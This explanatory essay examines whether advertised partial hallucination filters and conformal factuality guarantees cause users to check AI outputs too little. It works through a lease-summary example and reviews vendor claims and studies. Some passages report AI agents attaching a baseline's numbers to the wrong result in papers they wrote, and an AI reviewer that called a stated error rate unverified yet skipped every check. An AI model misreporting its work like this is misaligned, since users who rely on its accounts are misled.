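# Do Partial Faithfulness Guarantees Make Users Over-Rely on AI Outputs?

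## What a partial guarantee is, and what counts as over-reliance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI summaries, sometimes produce plausible but unsupported statements, called hallucinations. Software companies now sell filters that check an answer for hallucinations before the user sees it, and they advertise the filtering as a reason to trust the product. These filters are partial, since some remove most errors but not all, and others deal with only one kind of error, such as invented citations. The worry is that the advertising raises users' trust more than the filter justifies.

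Suppose a shop owner wants to end her forty-page lease early. She gives it to a tool whose maker advertises "hallucination-filtered" summaries, and reads in the summary that she can end the lease on sixty days' notice. She has to decide whether to check this in the lease itself. Finding the clause would take her fifteen minutes, and acting on a wrong notice period could cost her months of rent.

Vendors of real products use similar language. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, announced its filter in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) with the claim that it "Filters over 75% hallucinated responses". By April 2026 its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, offered "provably truthful responses" from a second kind of check, which tests answers against rules drawn from a customer's documents.

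### Faithful, factual, filtered

A hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI system that its source or the facts do not support. Faithfulness is an output's agreement with the source it should rest on, while factuality is its agreement with the facts. If the source is wrong, a faithful output is wrong too.

Suppose the shop owner and her landlord signed a letter two years ago that raised the notice period to six months. The sentence "The tenant may end the lease on sixty days' notice" is then faithful to the lease but false. A filter that checks only whether the summary matches the lease will pass the sentence, which is the correct result for that test.

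Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, deliberately created a case of this kind, which he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He wrote on his own website that he had won a hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists, a contest he had invented. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the result. An AI output can also contradict an accurate source. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times story, describes an AI Overview (the summary Google puts above its search results) that linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. An unfaithful sentence can also be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarisation, gives the example of "water is odorless", which is correct but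 contradicts a passage stating that water has a smell.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), human judges found 26.9% of one model's one-sentence article summaries faithful, and another 7.8% unfaithful but true. The gap between truth and faithfulness looks far larger in a test by the AI startup Oumi, which put some 4,000 factual questions to Google in early 2026. About 91% of the AI Overviews it could assess contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Oumi checked only the requested fact for correctness but every claim in the overview for support. Google objected that the questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

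So a "hallucination rate" means little without a stated standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standards. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if any of its claims lacks support in the reference text. Under the factual criterion, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific checkable claim, such as a date or a name, is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated only under the faithfulness criterion. The researchers had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and then gave AI judges the same task. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge's verdicts were closer to the human labels when its instructions used the factual criterion instead of the faithfulness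 criterion.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a third definition of hallucination that counts only confident errors, so a wrong answer with a proper hedge would not qualify. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools for legal research, found that marketing material often left the term undefined.

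### Three ways to be partial

A partial faithfulness guarantee is a promise that a hallucination filter limits unsupported claims to a stated rate, or within a stated scope, without removing them all. A hallucination filter scores the claims in an AI answer and removes, flags or blurs those it judges unsupported. Some filters score the whole response at once. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes an AWS filter that gives each response a grounding score and blocks responses that score below a threshold the customer sets.

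A guarantee can be partial in its **rate**. The shop owner needs to know the residual error rate, the share of claims that are still wrong after filtering. She can't work that out from "over 75%" without the starting rate, which AWS did not give. If 20 responses in 100 start out hallucinated and the filter blocks 15 of them, 5 of the remaining 85 are bad, or about 6%. If only 4 in 100 start out bad, the same filter leaves 1 in 97. Vendors don't remove every error because removing the last ones also removes many correct answers. A filter relies on confidence scores, which are often similar for right and wrong answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. AWS does not let customers set the threshold to 1, because that would block all content.

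A guarantee can be partial in its **scope**. The legal publisher LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations when it launched Lexis+ AI. According to the small print, which LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* recovered from web archives, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A citation can meet that promise and still mislead. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out that it might be hallucination-free only in the sense that the cited case exists. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, it answered one question with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Counting both false statements and false claims of support, they found that the 2024 versions of the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters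 tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools have improved a great deal since. A vendor can also narrow the scope by severity, as Pieces Technologies did with the "severe hallucination" rate it advertised to hospitals.

Finally, a guarantee can be partial in its **conditions**. The basic tier of the AWS filter supports English, French and Spanish, but not conversational uses. It accepts a source of up to 100,000 characters, which a dense forty-page lease could exceed. AWS tells customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data, since the same response can score differently. Even conformal filtering, a statistical method with a proven bound on errors, guarantees that bound only for inputs like those used to set it up. The customer who configures the filter can read about these conditions, but the shop owner sees only a two-word badge.

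### Trust, checking and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude or belief about how dependable a system is. Checking is comparing an output with another source before acting on it. Reliance is acting on the output. People conflate the three in ordinary speech, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, criticizes research for often doing the same.

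Trust, checking and action can each change without the others. The badge might raise the shop owner's opinion of the tool while her accountant still insists on seeing the clause behind every figure. She then trusts the tool more but checks and acts as before. Or an update might put a link to the lease beside each sentence, so that a check takes ten seconds. She starts opening the links and finds that the clauses match, so she checks more, but her trust doesn't change and she does what she would have done anyway. Or her solicitor, to whom she used to send questions like this one, might retire. She now acts on the summary, though she doesn't trust the tool more or open the lease more often.

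Interviews with students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something like the last case. The students doubted AI's competence, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily because asking a machine carried none of the social discomfort of asking an expert. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but it fits the explanation in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A survey showing that a badge raises trust would therefore not show whether anyone checks less. Chat logs record what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, mostly do not show their beliefs or later decisions.

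Over-reliance is accepting outputs with less checking than their residual error rate and the stakes warrant, and under-reliance is rejecting or checking them more than those two factors warrant. Calibrated reliance rises and falls with the actual chance that an output is right.

Most experiments use a simpler score. Raees and Papangelis give the usual version, in which a user over-relies by accepting a wrong answer and under-relies by rejecting a right one. This works in a laboratory because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, but a user doesn't know and can only choose how much to check. If one sentence in a thousand is wrong and the subject is a café's opening hours, skipping the check is sensible, even if the café turns out to be shut. If one in twenty is wrong and months of rent depend on it, the shop owner who sends her notice unchecked has over-relied, even if the sentence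 happens to be right. The laboratory score is still useful for counting the wrong answers that users accept.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether partial guarantees make users over-rely mixes two questions: whether users trust the output more than the filter warrants, and whether more errors get through than would without the filter. Some arithmetic shows how the answers can differ.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Without a filter, a user checks a random 80% of the claims and spots every error among them, so 20 errors get through. A filter that removes 75 of the wrong claims and none of the right ones leaves 25 errors among 925 claims, a residual error rate of 2.7%.

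- Suppose she believes the filter catches everything but still checks half the claims out of habit. Her trust is far too high. About 12 errors get through, fewer than before.
- Suppose instead she knows the 2.7% figure exactly, decides that for her purposes it is good enough, and stops checking. Her trust is exactly right. All 25 errors get through, more than before. If the stakes really are low, she is not over-relying either.

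In this example, the filter leaves her worse off only if she cuts her checking from 80% of claims to below 20%. Someone who never checked has no checking to cut, so the filter reduces the errors that get through from 100 to 25. The answer to the second question therefore depends on how much people checked before they had the filter, which testing the filter alone does not measure.

### What one might expect

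An advertised filter may make users less careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) argues that promoting a tool as already vetted invites users to treat its output as checked. Some lawyers report doing this. LLRX quotes an attorney who used an AI drafting program called Eve after the vendor's training sessions assured the firm that it had safeguards against hallucinations. Another filer cited LexisNexis's wording in defence and was fined $3,500. These cases concern the relevant kind of claim, but they are weak evidence because people facing sanctions have reason to blame the vendor, and lawyers whose filtered citations were correct never have to explain themselves to a judge.

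The opposing expectation is that a partial guarantee could correct the distrust many people already feel. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Only six expressed unrestricted trust in language models, and 31% of the users reported losing much of their trust because of hallucinations. Some said they trusted an answer fully when a mistake would not matter and less when it would. Distrust can also be harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. If users start out more wary than the error rate warrants, an honest claim that a product has improved ought to make them rely on it more. A rise in reliance after the badge appears would then be appropriate, and a critic would have to show that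 it went too far.

The two sides mostly cite different measurements. Ryser and colleagues recorded what people said about their trust, in a sample recruited through university channels, LinkedIn and e-mail. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Both findings can be true, since people may voice doubts and still not check. The 66% figure also supports the lulling argument less than it seems to, because those employees have little checking left to give up. A filter would probably spare them errors whatever they believed about it. The people a badge could harm are those who check now and would stop, and they were not asked about a filter in either survey.

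## What a hallucination filter guarantees and what it lets through

How much checking a careful user can skip depends on how many errors the filter leaves behind. Conformal factuality filtering deletes low-scoring claims, with the cut-off set so that a stated error limit provably holds. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), and researchers have since produced many variants. Its guarantee is stronger than a removal rate that a vendor measured on its own test set, so its limitations matter for weaker filters too.

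### Setting the threshold

The vendor first collects a calibration set: typical answers in which a person or a second model has marked every claim true or false. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, describe how the procedure goes on from there:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims. "The lease runs for ten years and allows subletting" becomes two claims.
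2. Give each claim a score for how likely it is to be true. The score can come from the answering model's own word probabilities, from a second model's stated confidence, or from a comparison with a source text.
3. For each calibration answer, write down the highest score that any false claim received. A cut-off at that score would have removed every error in the answer.
4. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold. Here α is the share of failures the vendor will tolerate, and the brackets mean "round up".
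5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose the maker of the shop owner's lease tool calibrates on 19 summaries and sets α at 0.1. Since (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th of the 19 numbers. Say the 18th is 0.83 and the 19th is 0.91. In the shop owner's own summary, the sentence about sixty days' notice scores 0.88, so the filter keeps it. A sentence about her deposit scores 0.79, so the filter removes it, whether or not it is true.

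The guarantee can be proved by counting. Suppose we knew the same number for her summary, the highest score of any false claim in it. If her lease is the same sort of case as the 19 others, her number is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions when all 20 are sorted from lowest to highest. The filter leaves an error in her summary only if her number is 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance.

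The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, even if they are random. But random scores would often place false claims near the top, so the threshold would be very high and the filter would delete nearly every claim, including true ones.

The version of the proof in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) requires α to be at least 1/(n+1), where n is the number of labelled answers in the calibration set. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least 9 labelled answers, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a rank that does not exist, and the only safe setting deletes every claim.

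The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the vendor might have drawn. With only 19 summaries, about one set in twelve would produce a filter that leaves an error in more than 20% of answers. With 1,000 summaries, the true share of answers without errors is usually within a percentage point or two of 90%.

### Answers and claims

A 90% guarantee of this kind limits the share of answers that contain any false claim. An answer counts as one failure whether it keeps one false claim or five, a rigidity that Kuwahara and colleagues criticise. Suppose 1,000 filtered answers contain ten claims each. The guarantee allows 100 of these answers to contain errors. The share of all 10,000 claims that are false is then 1% if each of the 100 has one false claim, and 5% if each has five.

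So a vendor can't work out the residual error rate, which is a share of claims, from a conformal guarantee. A user who takes "90%" to mean that one sentence in ten is wrong will trust the tool too little in this example. Someone who reads "99% of claims are correct" may not realise that one ten-claim answer in ten could contain an error. The shop owner will act on a single sentence, so the claim figure is closer to what she needs, although it counts an error in the notice period the same as one in the landlord's postal address.

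Some researchers have built filters that directly limit the share of claims that are false. This is difficult because the procedure above relies on a stricter threshold always being safer, and a stricter threshold can raise this share. For example, if one of an answer's ten claims is false, deleting a true claim raises the share from 10% to about 11%.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) addresses this for models that describe images. It tests every candidate threshold on 400 calibration prompts and adds a safety margin to each result. With up to 20,000 thresholds tested, some would pass by chance, and correcting for this raises a nominal 10% limit to as much as 17%. Even this looser limit holds only with 90% probability.

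*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the strictest setting and loosens it only as long as every setting so far has met the limit. On medical questions, the method held the share of false claims closer to the target than existing methods did and kept more of the true claims. But its proof needs an extra assumption, roughly that swapping one calibration example for another would not change the result much.

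A filter can meet a limit on the average share of false claims even when the answers users read exceed it. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compute the share within each answer and then average over answers, counting an answer with no claims left as 0% false. If half the answers are empty and 20% of the claims in each of the others are false, the average is 10%, but every answer with anything to read is 20% false.

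### Averages over topics

The guarantee also averages over all users' questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the filter fails on 4% of the easy ones and 34% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is then 10% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34%). The vendor can truthfully advertise a 90% success rate, but a customer who asks only hard questions will get errors in about a third of her answers.

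Rubashevskii and colleagues measured gaps of this kind. They had small open models write 300 long answers in each of eight categories, such as biographies, artworks and films, and used GPT-4o to label the claims. They set one threshold for all eight categories, aiming for 80% of answers to be error-free. For Google's Gemma-3 12B, the average across categories was 80.0%, as the theory predicts, but only 65% of the answers about artworks were error-free. The table gives the share of error-free answers under that single threshold and under two remedies.

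| Category | One threshold for all | Separate threshold per category | Threshold adapted to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Events | 74.0% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight categories | 6.45 points | 0.50 points | 0.85 points |

Separate thresholds come closest to the target, but the vendor must know the category of each incoming question and label enough answers in every category. Rubashevskii and colleagues' adaptive method needs neither. It trains a small neural network to predict from a question's wording how strict the threshold needs to be, rescales the scores to match, and calibrates on the rescaled scores. If the network predicts badly, the overall guarantee still holds, but less evenly across topics.

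They also tried an earlier method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), which enforces the guarantee for groups that the vendor names in advance. It was conservative, leaving 81% to 83% of answers in each category free of errors.

None of these remedies gives a guarantee for the individual user. The category "artworks" includes both the Mona Lisa and paintings that hardly anyone has written about. A vendor that calibrated separately for commercial leases could still do badly on leases amended by a later letter, like the shop owner's.

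### When the guarantee breaks

The counting argument works only if the new answer is the same kind of answer as those used for calibration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it is not, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They gave open models a reference text and had them write biographies, solve competition mathematics problems and answer questions people had typed into search engines. They calibrated the filter either on 50 queries the same model had answered or on 50 human-labelled examples GPT-4 had written for Mohri and Hashimoto's study.

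With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and it fell furthest in mathematics. Some scorers appeared to withstand the change, but they deleted far more true claims, and they failed when the researchers switched to another answering model. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same answering model and scorer as the deployed system. Vendors replace their models often, so a guarantee calibrated on one model may not hold for its replacement.

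In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers with false ones. To keep these realistic, they used only claims that a language model judged it might have produced. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose, and in mathematics it fell rapidly even at 10%. A deployed system is unlikely to go suddenly from error-free answers to half-false ones, so the 10% condition is more informative than the 50% condition.

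A vendor could try to prepare by planting false claims in the calibration set too. When 25% of the test claims were fake, calibrating with 10% fake claims left the filter far below its target. Calibrating with 25% brought the filter back to its target, but raised the threshold so much that many more answers came out empty. In practice, the vendor would also have to guess the right proportion in advance.

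The labels are another weak point. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students judge 200 claims from the biographies, and the students agreed on only 73% of them. GPT-5-nano, which supplied the study's labels, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. That is a fair defence of using the model, since it agreed with each student at least as often as they agreed with each other. But "90% of answers contain no false claim" still depends on one labeller's opinion, and a second labeller might dispute about a quarter of the verdicts.

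### What filtering does to the answer

When the scorer is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the filter removes many correct claims. In the test with Gemma-3 12B, the single threshold removed 81% of the correct claims and left between four and five claims per answer, and one answer in five still contained an error. The adaptive method removed almost as many correct claims. These are small models writing from memory, so a strong model working from a document should lose fewer.

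A larger scorer does not reliably improve the filter. In the biography tests by Chen and colleagues, a Qwen3 scorer with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Small models trained only to judge whether a text supports a sentence matched or beat general-purpose language models on the same tests, with far less computation. In mathematics, the general-purpose models kept more of the true claims.

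When the threshold is high enough, the filter removes every claim in an answer. By convention, researchers count an empty answer as error-free, which makes the filter look better than it is. Suppose a vendor filters 100 answers, of which 40 come out empty and 10 contain an error. The guarantee of 90% holds, yet 10 of the 60 answers that users can read, or 17%, contain an error. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are free of errors. An empty summary protects the shop owner from a wrong notice period, but she then has to read the forty pages herself.

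Filtering can also leave a list of disconnected sentences, so developers often have a language model rewrite what remains as smooth prose. The guarantee applies only to the list, not the rewritten text. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that rewriting brings back the risk of invented claims. A rewrite could also change a claim's meaning without adding a new fact, for example by shortening "sixty days' notice after the fifth year" to "sixty days' notice".

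Their alternative accepts or rejects each answer as a whole. The system draws complete answers from the model, multiplies the scores of the claims in each one, and keeps only answers whose product exceeds a calibrated threshold. It can also decline to answer. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method met the same error limits as claim-by-claim filtering and produced more useful answers. The gain was largest where claims depended on one another.

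Dependence between claims is a particular problem in reasoning, because deleting step three of a calculation leaves step four without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) builds on work by Rubin-Toles and colleagues that maps which claims depend on others. Under this stricter standard, a claim counts as sound only if it is correct and follows from the remaining claims before it. When a step fails, Mo and colleagues' system returns to the last verified step and tries another continuation.

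Kuwahara and colleagues address omission, which a factuality filter does not detect. A summary that leaves out the break clause contains no false claim about it. Their method copies sentences word for word from the source, so they cannot misquote the lease. It sets the threshold so that, with a stated probability, the summary keeps a chosen share of the sentences that people marked as important. They also tried having a language model polish the extracted sentences, but they acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to the polished version.

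### What a "verified" label covers

Many filters offer no statistical guarantee and simply check claims against a source. What the label means then depends on what the check compares. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, describes a system in which conventional software picks the best credit cards for a customer and a language model writes the explanation. Along with each sentence, the model must fill in a form that lists the evidence, names and numbers the sentence relies on. VerityGate then applies four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

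- Every piece of evidence on the form exists in the software's output.
- Every name on the form is on a list of allowed names.
- Every number on the form exactly matches an allowed number.
- The evidence is of the type that this kind of claim requires. A claim that a card's fee is worth paying, for instance, must cite the break-even calculation.

The user sees only the sentences that pass all four gates, but the gates check only the form, not the sentence. The same model writes both, so anything it leaves off the form is not checked. In a small study with three human raters, one claim mentioned "general purchases", a phrase that was not on the allowed list. The claim passed because the model had left the form blank, and all three raters rejected it. The opposite error was more common in that sample. VerityGate rejected numbers in four claims, mostly because of formatting such as "2400.0"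 in place of "2400.00", but the raters accepted them.

For this reason, Gupta warns that companies must not present the "verified" label "as a guarantee of complete factual accuracy" and must tell users what it covers. The gap between what the label covers and complete accuracy is easy to miss because the label appears beside the sentence but describes the form.

Before any repair, VerityGate rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but Gupta stresses that these are not hallucination rates. Of the claims still rejected after the models had one chance to correct them, at least 97% had failed the fourth gate, usually because the model had cited real evidence of the wrong type. A marketing department could present the first figure as "blocks 80% of unverified claims", and a reader would assume that the model had invented 80% of its claims. After the repair step,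 the strict gates left 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 1.3% of Sonnet's with no verified claims.

A filter that checks a claim against the right text can still accept an error. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined whether each number reported in research papers written by AI agents came from the experiment the paper named. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand, and 211 were actual results. Of these results, 53 lacked proper support, and 47 of those were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a baseline model's score reported for the new method.

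The obvious check is to search the agent's files for the number in each claim. This search accepted 208 of the 211 claims, and 158 of those (76%) were traceable to the right result, compared with 75% of all claims before filtering. The search removed almost nothing because misplaced numbers still appear somewhere in the files. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's output, and the best match was a configuration setting.

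Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, designed for precision, that compares the words around the number with the label on the matching entry. It also tries ten slightly different numbers and accepts the claim only if the original fits better than all of them. Of the 85 claims it accepted, 78 (92%) were traceable and seven were not.

They also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the human labellers had seen. The table compares the checks on the 129 claims the researchers had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

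| Check | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were traceable | Untraceable claims let through (of 35) | Traceable claims rejected (of 94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 127 | 74% | 33 | 0 |
| Language model | 102 | 89% | 11 | 3 |
| Context checker | 57 | 89% | 6 | 43 |
| Both language model and context checker | 52 | 98% | 1 | 43 |

Requiring both checks to agree gives the best accuracy but rejects almost half of the good claims, so a rejection is hard to interpret. In the sample the researchers held back for the final test, most of the claims the context checker did not certify were traceable, so a user who took a missing "verified" mark to mean "false" would usually be wrong.

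### Advertised and measured performance

Besides the starting rate, AWS's "over 75%" leaves out how much correct material the filter deletes. In the table, the language model removed 24 of the 35 bad claims (69%), while the context checker removed 29 (83%) and would look clearly better in an advertisement. Yet the claims each one accepted were wrong equally often, about 11% of the time, because the context checker also removed so many correct ones.

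The 69% comes from a general-purpose model, not the AWS product, working on hard cases where the wrong number usually does exist in the files. It still suggests that "over 75%" is believable for a good grounding check, and that such a check lets through a sizeable minority of errors. AWS overstates what its rule-based check can prove when it uses the phrase "provably truthful responses". A proof shows only that an answer follows from the rules, and rules drawn from the shop owner's lease would omit the later letter.

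The error range that Magesh and colleagues measured for legal research tools in 2024 is too old to use as the residual error rate of a tool sold today. Better models reduce the errors, but a promise about linked citations still covers fewer kinds of error than an audit that also counts misstatements of the law.

The later studies instead show how much a filter's results depend on the model whose output it checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their context checker on 99 papers by nine AI agents. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and between 8% and 17% for seven of the others. The checker misses many sound claims, so the low figures don't mean that most of those numbers were wrong. But its detection rate on traceable claims did not seem to vary by agent, which suggests that the agents differed. The same filter can therefore let through very different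 numbers of errors from two models, so a customer can't assume that the error rate left after filtering one model's output applies to another's.

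## How much checking a filter should save

To decide whether to check a claim, a user needs to know the residual error rate, how much effort the check takes, and how much she would lose by acting on a wrong claim. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by that loss, exceeds the effort of checking.

### The checking rule

Suppose a tool makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and its filter removes 6 of the wrong claims and nothing else. That leaves 4 wrong claims among 94, or 4.3%. Checking a claim takes the user one minute, and acting on a wrong one wastes 50 minutes, so checking saves time on average whenever more than 2% of claims are wrong. At 4.3%, she should still check every claim she means to act on, because acting on an unchecked claim wastes about two minutes on average.

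The filter saves this user only 6 minutes, since checking all 100 claims took her 100 minutes and checking the remaining 94 takes 94. She could reasonably stop checking only if the filter removed 9 of the 10 errors, leaving 1 error in 91 claims (1.1%). Removing 8 would not be enough, because 2 of the remaining 92 claims (2.2%) would still be wrong.

If she reads the label as "1% wrong", she expects to lose half a minute on average per unchecked claim. A check takes longer than that, so she stops checking. This is over-reliance, because the four errors then take 200 minutes of her time, and checking would have taken 94.

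Many other users would be unaffected by the same misreading, which matters only to someone who loses between about 23 and 100 minutes to each error. Someone who loses more should check even at 1%, and someone who loses less is right to skip the check even at 4.3%. The shop owner with the forty-page lease is well above that range. If a wrong notice period would lose her the equivalent of 200 hours' work, a fifteen-minute check is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 1 in 800. Reading the label as "1% wrong" would therefore give her no reason to skip checking the clause.

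Faster checks are also worth doing in more cases. If a link to the source cut the user's check from a minute to twelve seconds, the threshold for checking would fall from 2% to 0.4%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, applies the same reasoning to whole tools. A tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything when checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as in copying fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as making the decision.

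### Checking for less time

Users can also shorten their checks instead of skipping them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search for an error that may or may not be in a draft. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Skipping the check then makes sense only if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 / (600 − 10)). Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(q/0.85%) minutes, where q is the share of drafts with an error.

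The table applies this formula to a filter that cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 4.3%.

| Situation | Rate the reader believes | Checking time per draft | Drafts that still go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| Filter, label read correctly | 4.3% | 8.1 minutes | 0.85% |
| Filter, label misread | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 3.6% |

A reader who knows the true error rate gets the filter's whole benefit as saved checking time, and just as many faulty drafts go out as before. The reader who believes the rate is 1% saves another seven minutes per draft, but the extra errors leave her nine minutes worse off overall. Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. For a draft with a 10% chance of error, a reader loses 33.5 minutes by believing a rate ten times too low and 7 minutes by believing one ten times too high.

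A user who misreads a label will be slow to discover the mistake by checking claims. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, the user with the 2% break-even point would need to check about 150 claims in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough for her to stop checking. If she checks only 20 claims and the true error rate is 4.3%, she has roughly a 40% chance of finding no errors.

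Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check would save time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. In one comparison, 30% were faulty. The reviewer missed no errors when the prompt stated that rate. When the prompt stated 3% instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

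This clearly demonstrates that a false accuracy figure can cause errors by reducing checking. But the reviewer had its costs written into the prompt and mostly did the calculation, and people rarely have such numbers. Interviews suggest that they follow a rough version of the rule anyway. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the tool had done well before.

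### When more errors get through

In the earlier example, a filter that removed 75% of errors left a user worse off only if she cut her checking from 80% of claims to below 20%. A general formula gives this break-even point for any filter. Let k be the share of claims she used to check, k′ the share she checks now, and r the share of errors the filter removes. Assume for the moment that her checks catch every error, that she picks claims at random, and that she uses the tool as much as before and for the same things. Without the filter, a share 1 − k of the original errors gets past her. With it, the share is (1 − r)(1 − k′). The number of errors getting through therefore rises only if

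(1 − r)(1 − k′) > 1 − k.

If the filter removes 30% of errors and she used to check half her claims, the condition becomes 0.7 × (1 − k′) > 0.5, so errors rise only if k′ falls below about 0.29. If r is at least as large as k, errors can't rise even if she stops checking, because the filter alone removes at least as many as she used to catch. In the example with 10 errors, someone who checked half her claims used to let about 5 through, and now at most 4 can get past her. She should still be checking at a 4.3% error rate, so she over-relies if she stops, even though she makes fewer mistakes than before.

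The table shows how far checking has to fall before the filter makes matters worse.

| Share of claims checked before | Filter removes 30% of errors | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 29% | cannot happen | cannot happen | cannot happen |
| 80% | below 71% | below 50% | below 20% | cannot happen |
| 95% | below 93% | below 88% | below 80% | below 50% |

Careful users have the most to lose if a filter leads them to check less. An accountant who checked 95% of figures before using a filter that removes three quarters of errors will let more errors through than before if they now check less than 80%.

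Nobody knows which row most users belong in. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students in technical fields, and 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. The KPMG and University of Melbourne study mentioned earlier found much less checking among employees. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and neither recorded what share of claims anyone checked. Pyae also found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and checking them. This is evidence against the idea that a badge that raises trust must reduce checking, but the survey used only one question to measure trust and one to measure checking, and such noisy measures can hide a weak link.

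### Relaxing the assumptions

Because users miss some errors in the claims they check, k should be the share of errors the user caught before the filter was added, which is smaller than the share of claims she checked. If she checked 80% of claims but spotted only half the errors in them, k is 0.4, and a filter that removes 40% of errors can't leave her worse off. A filter is therefore less likely to harm a user who checked poorly, as long as the errors it leaves are no harder to spot than the ones it removes.

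The errors that remain after filtering may well be harder to find. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that caused visible failures, but when faulty code passed the available tests, they often missed the fault while feeling confident that they had checked properly. A filter that removes only faults that cause visible failures therefore leaves users with the ones they are worst at finding.

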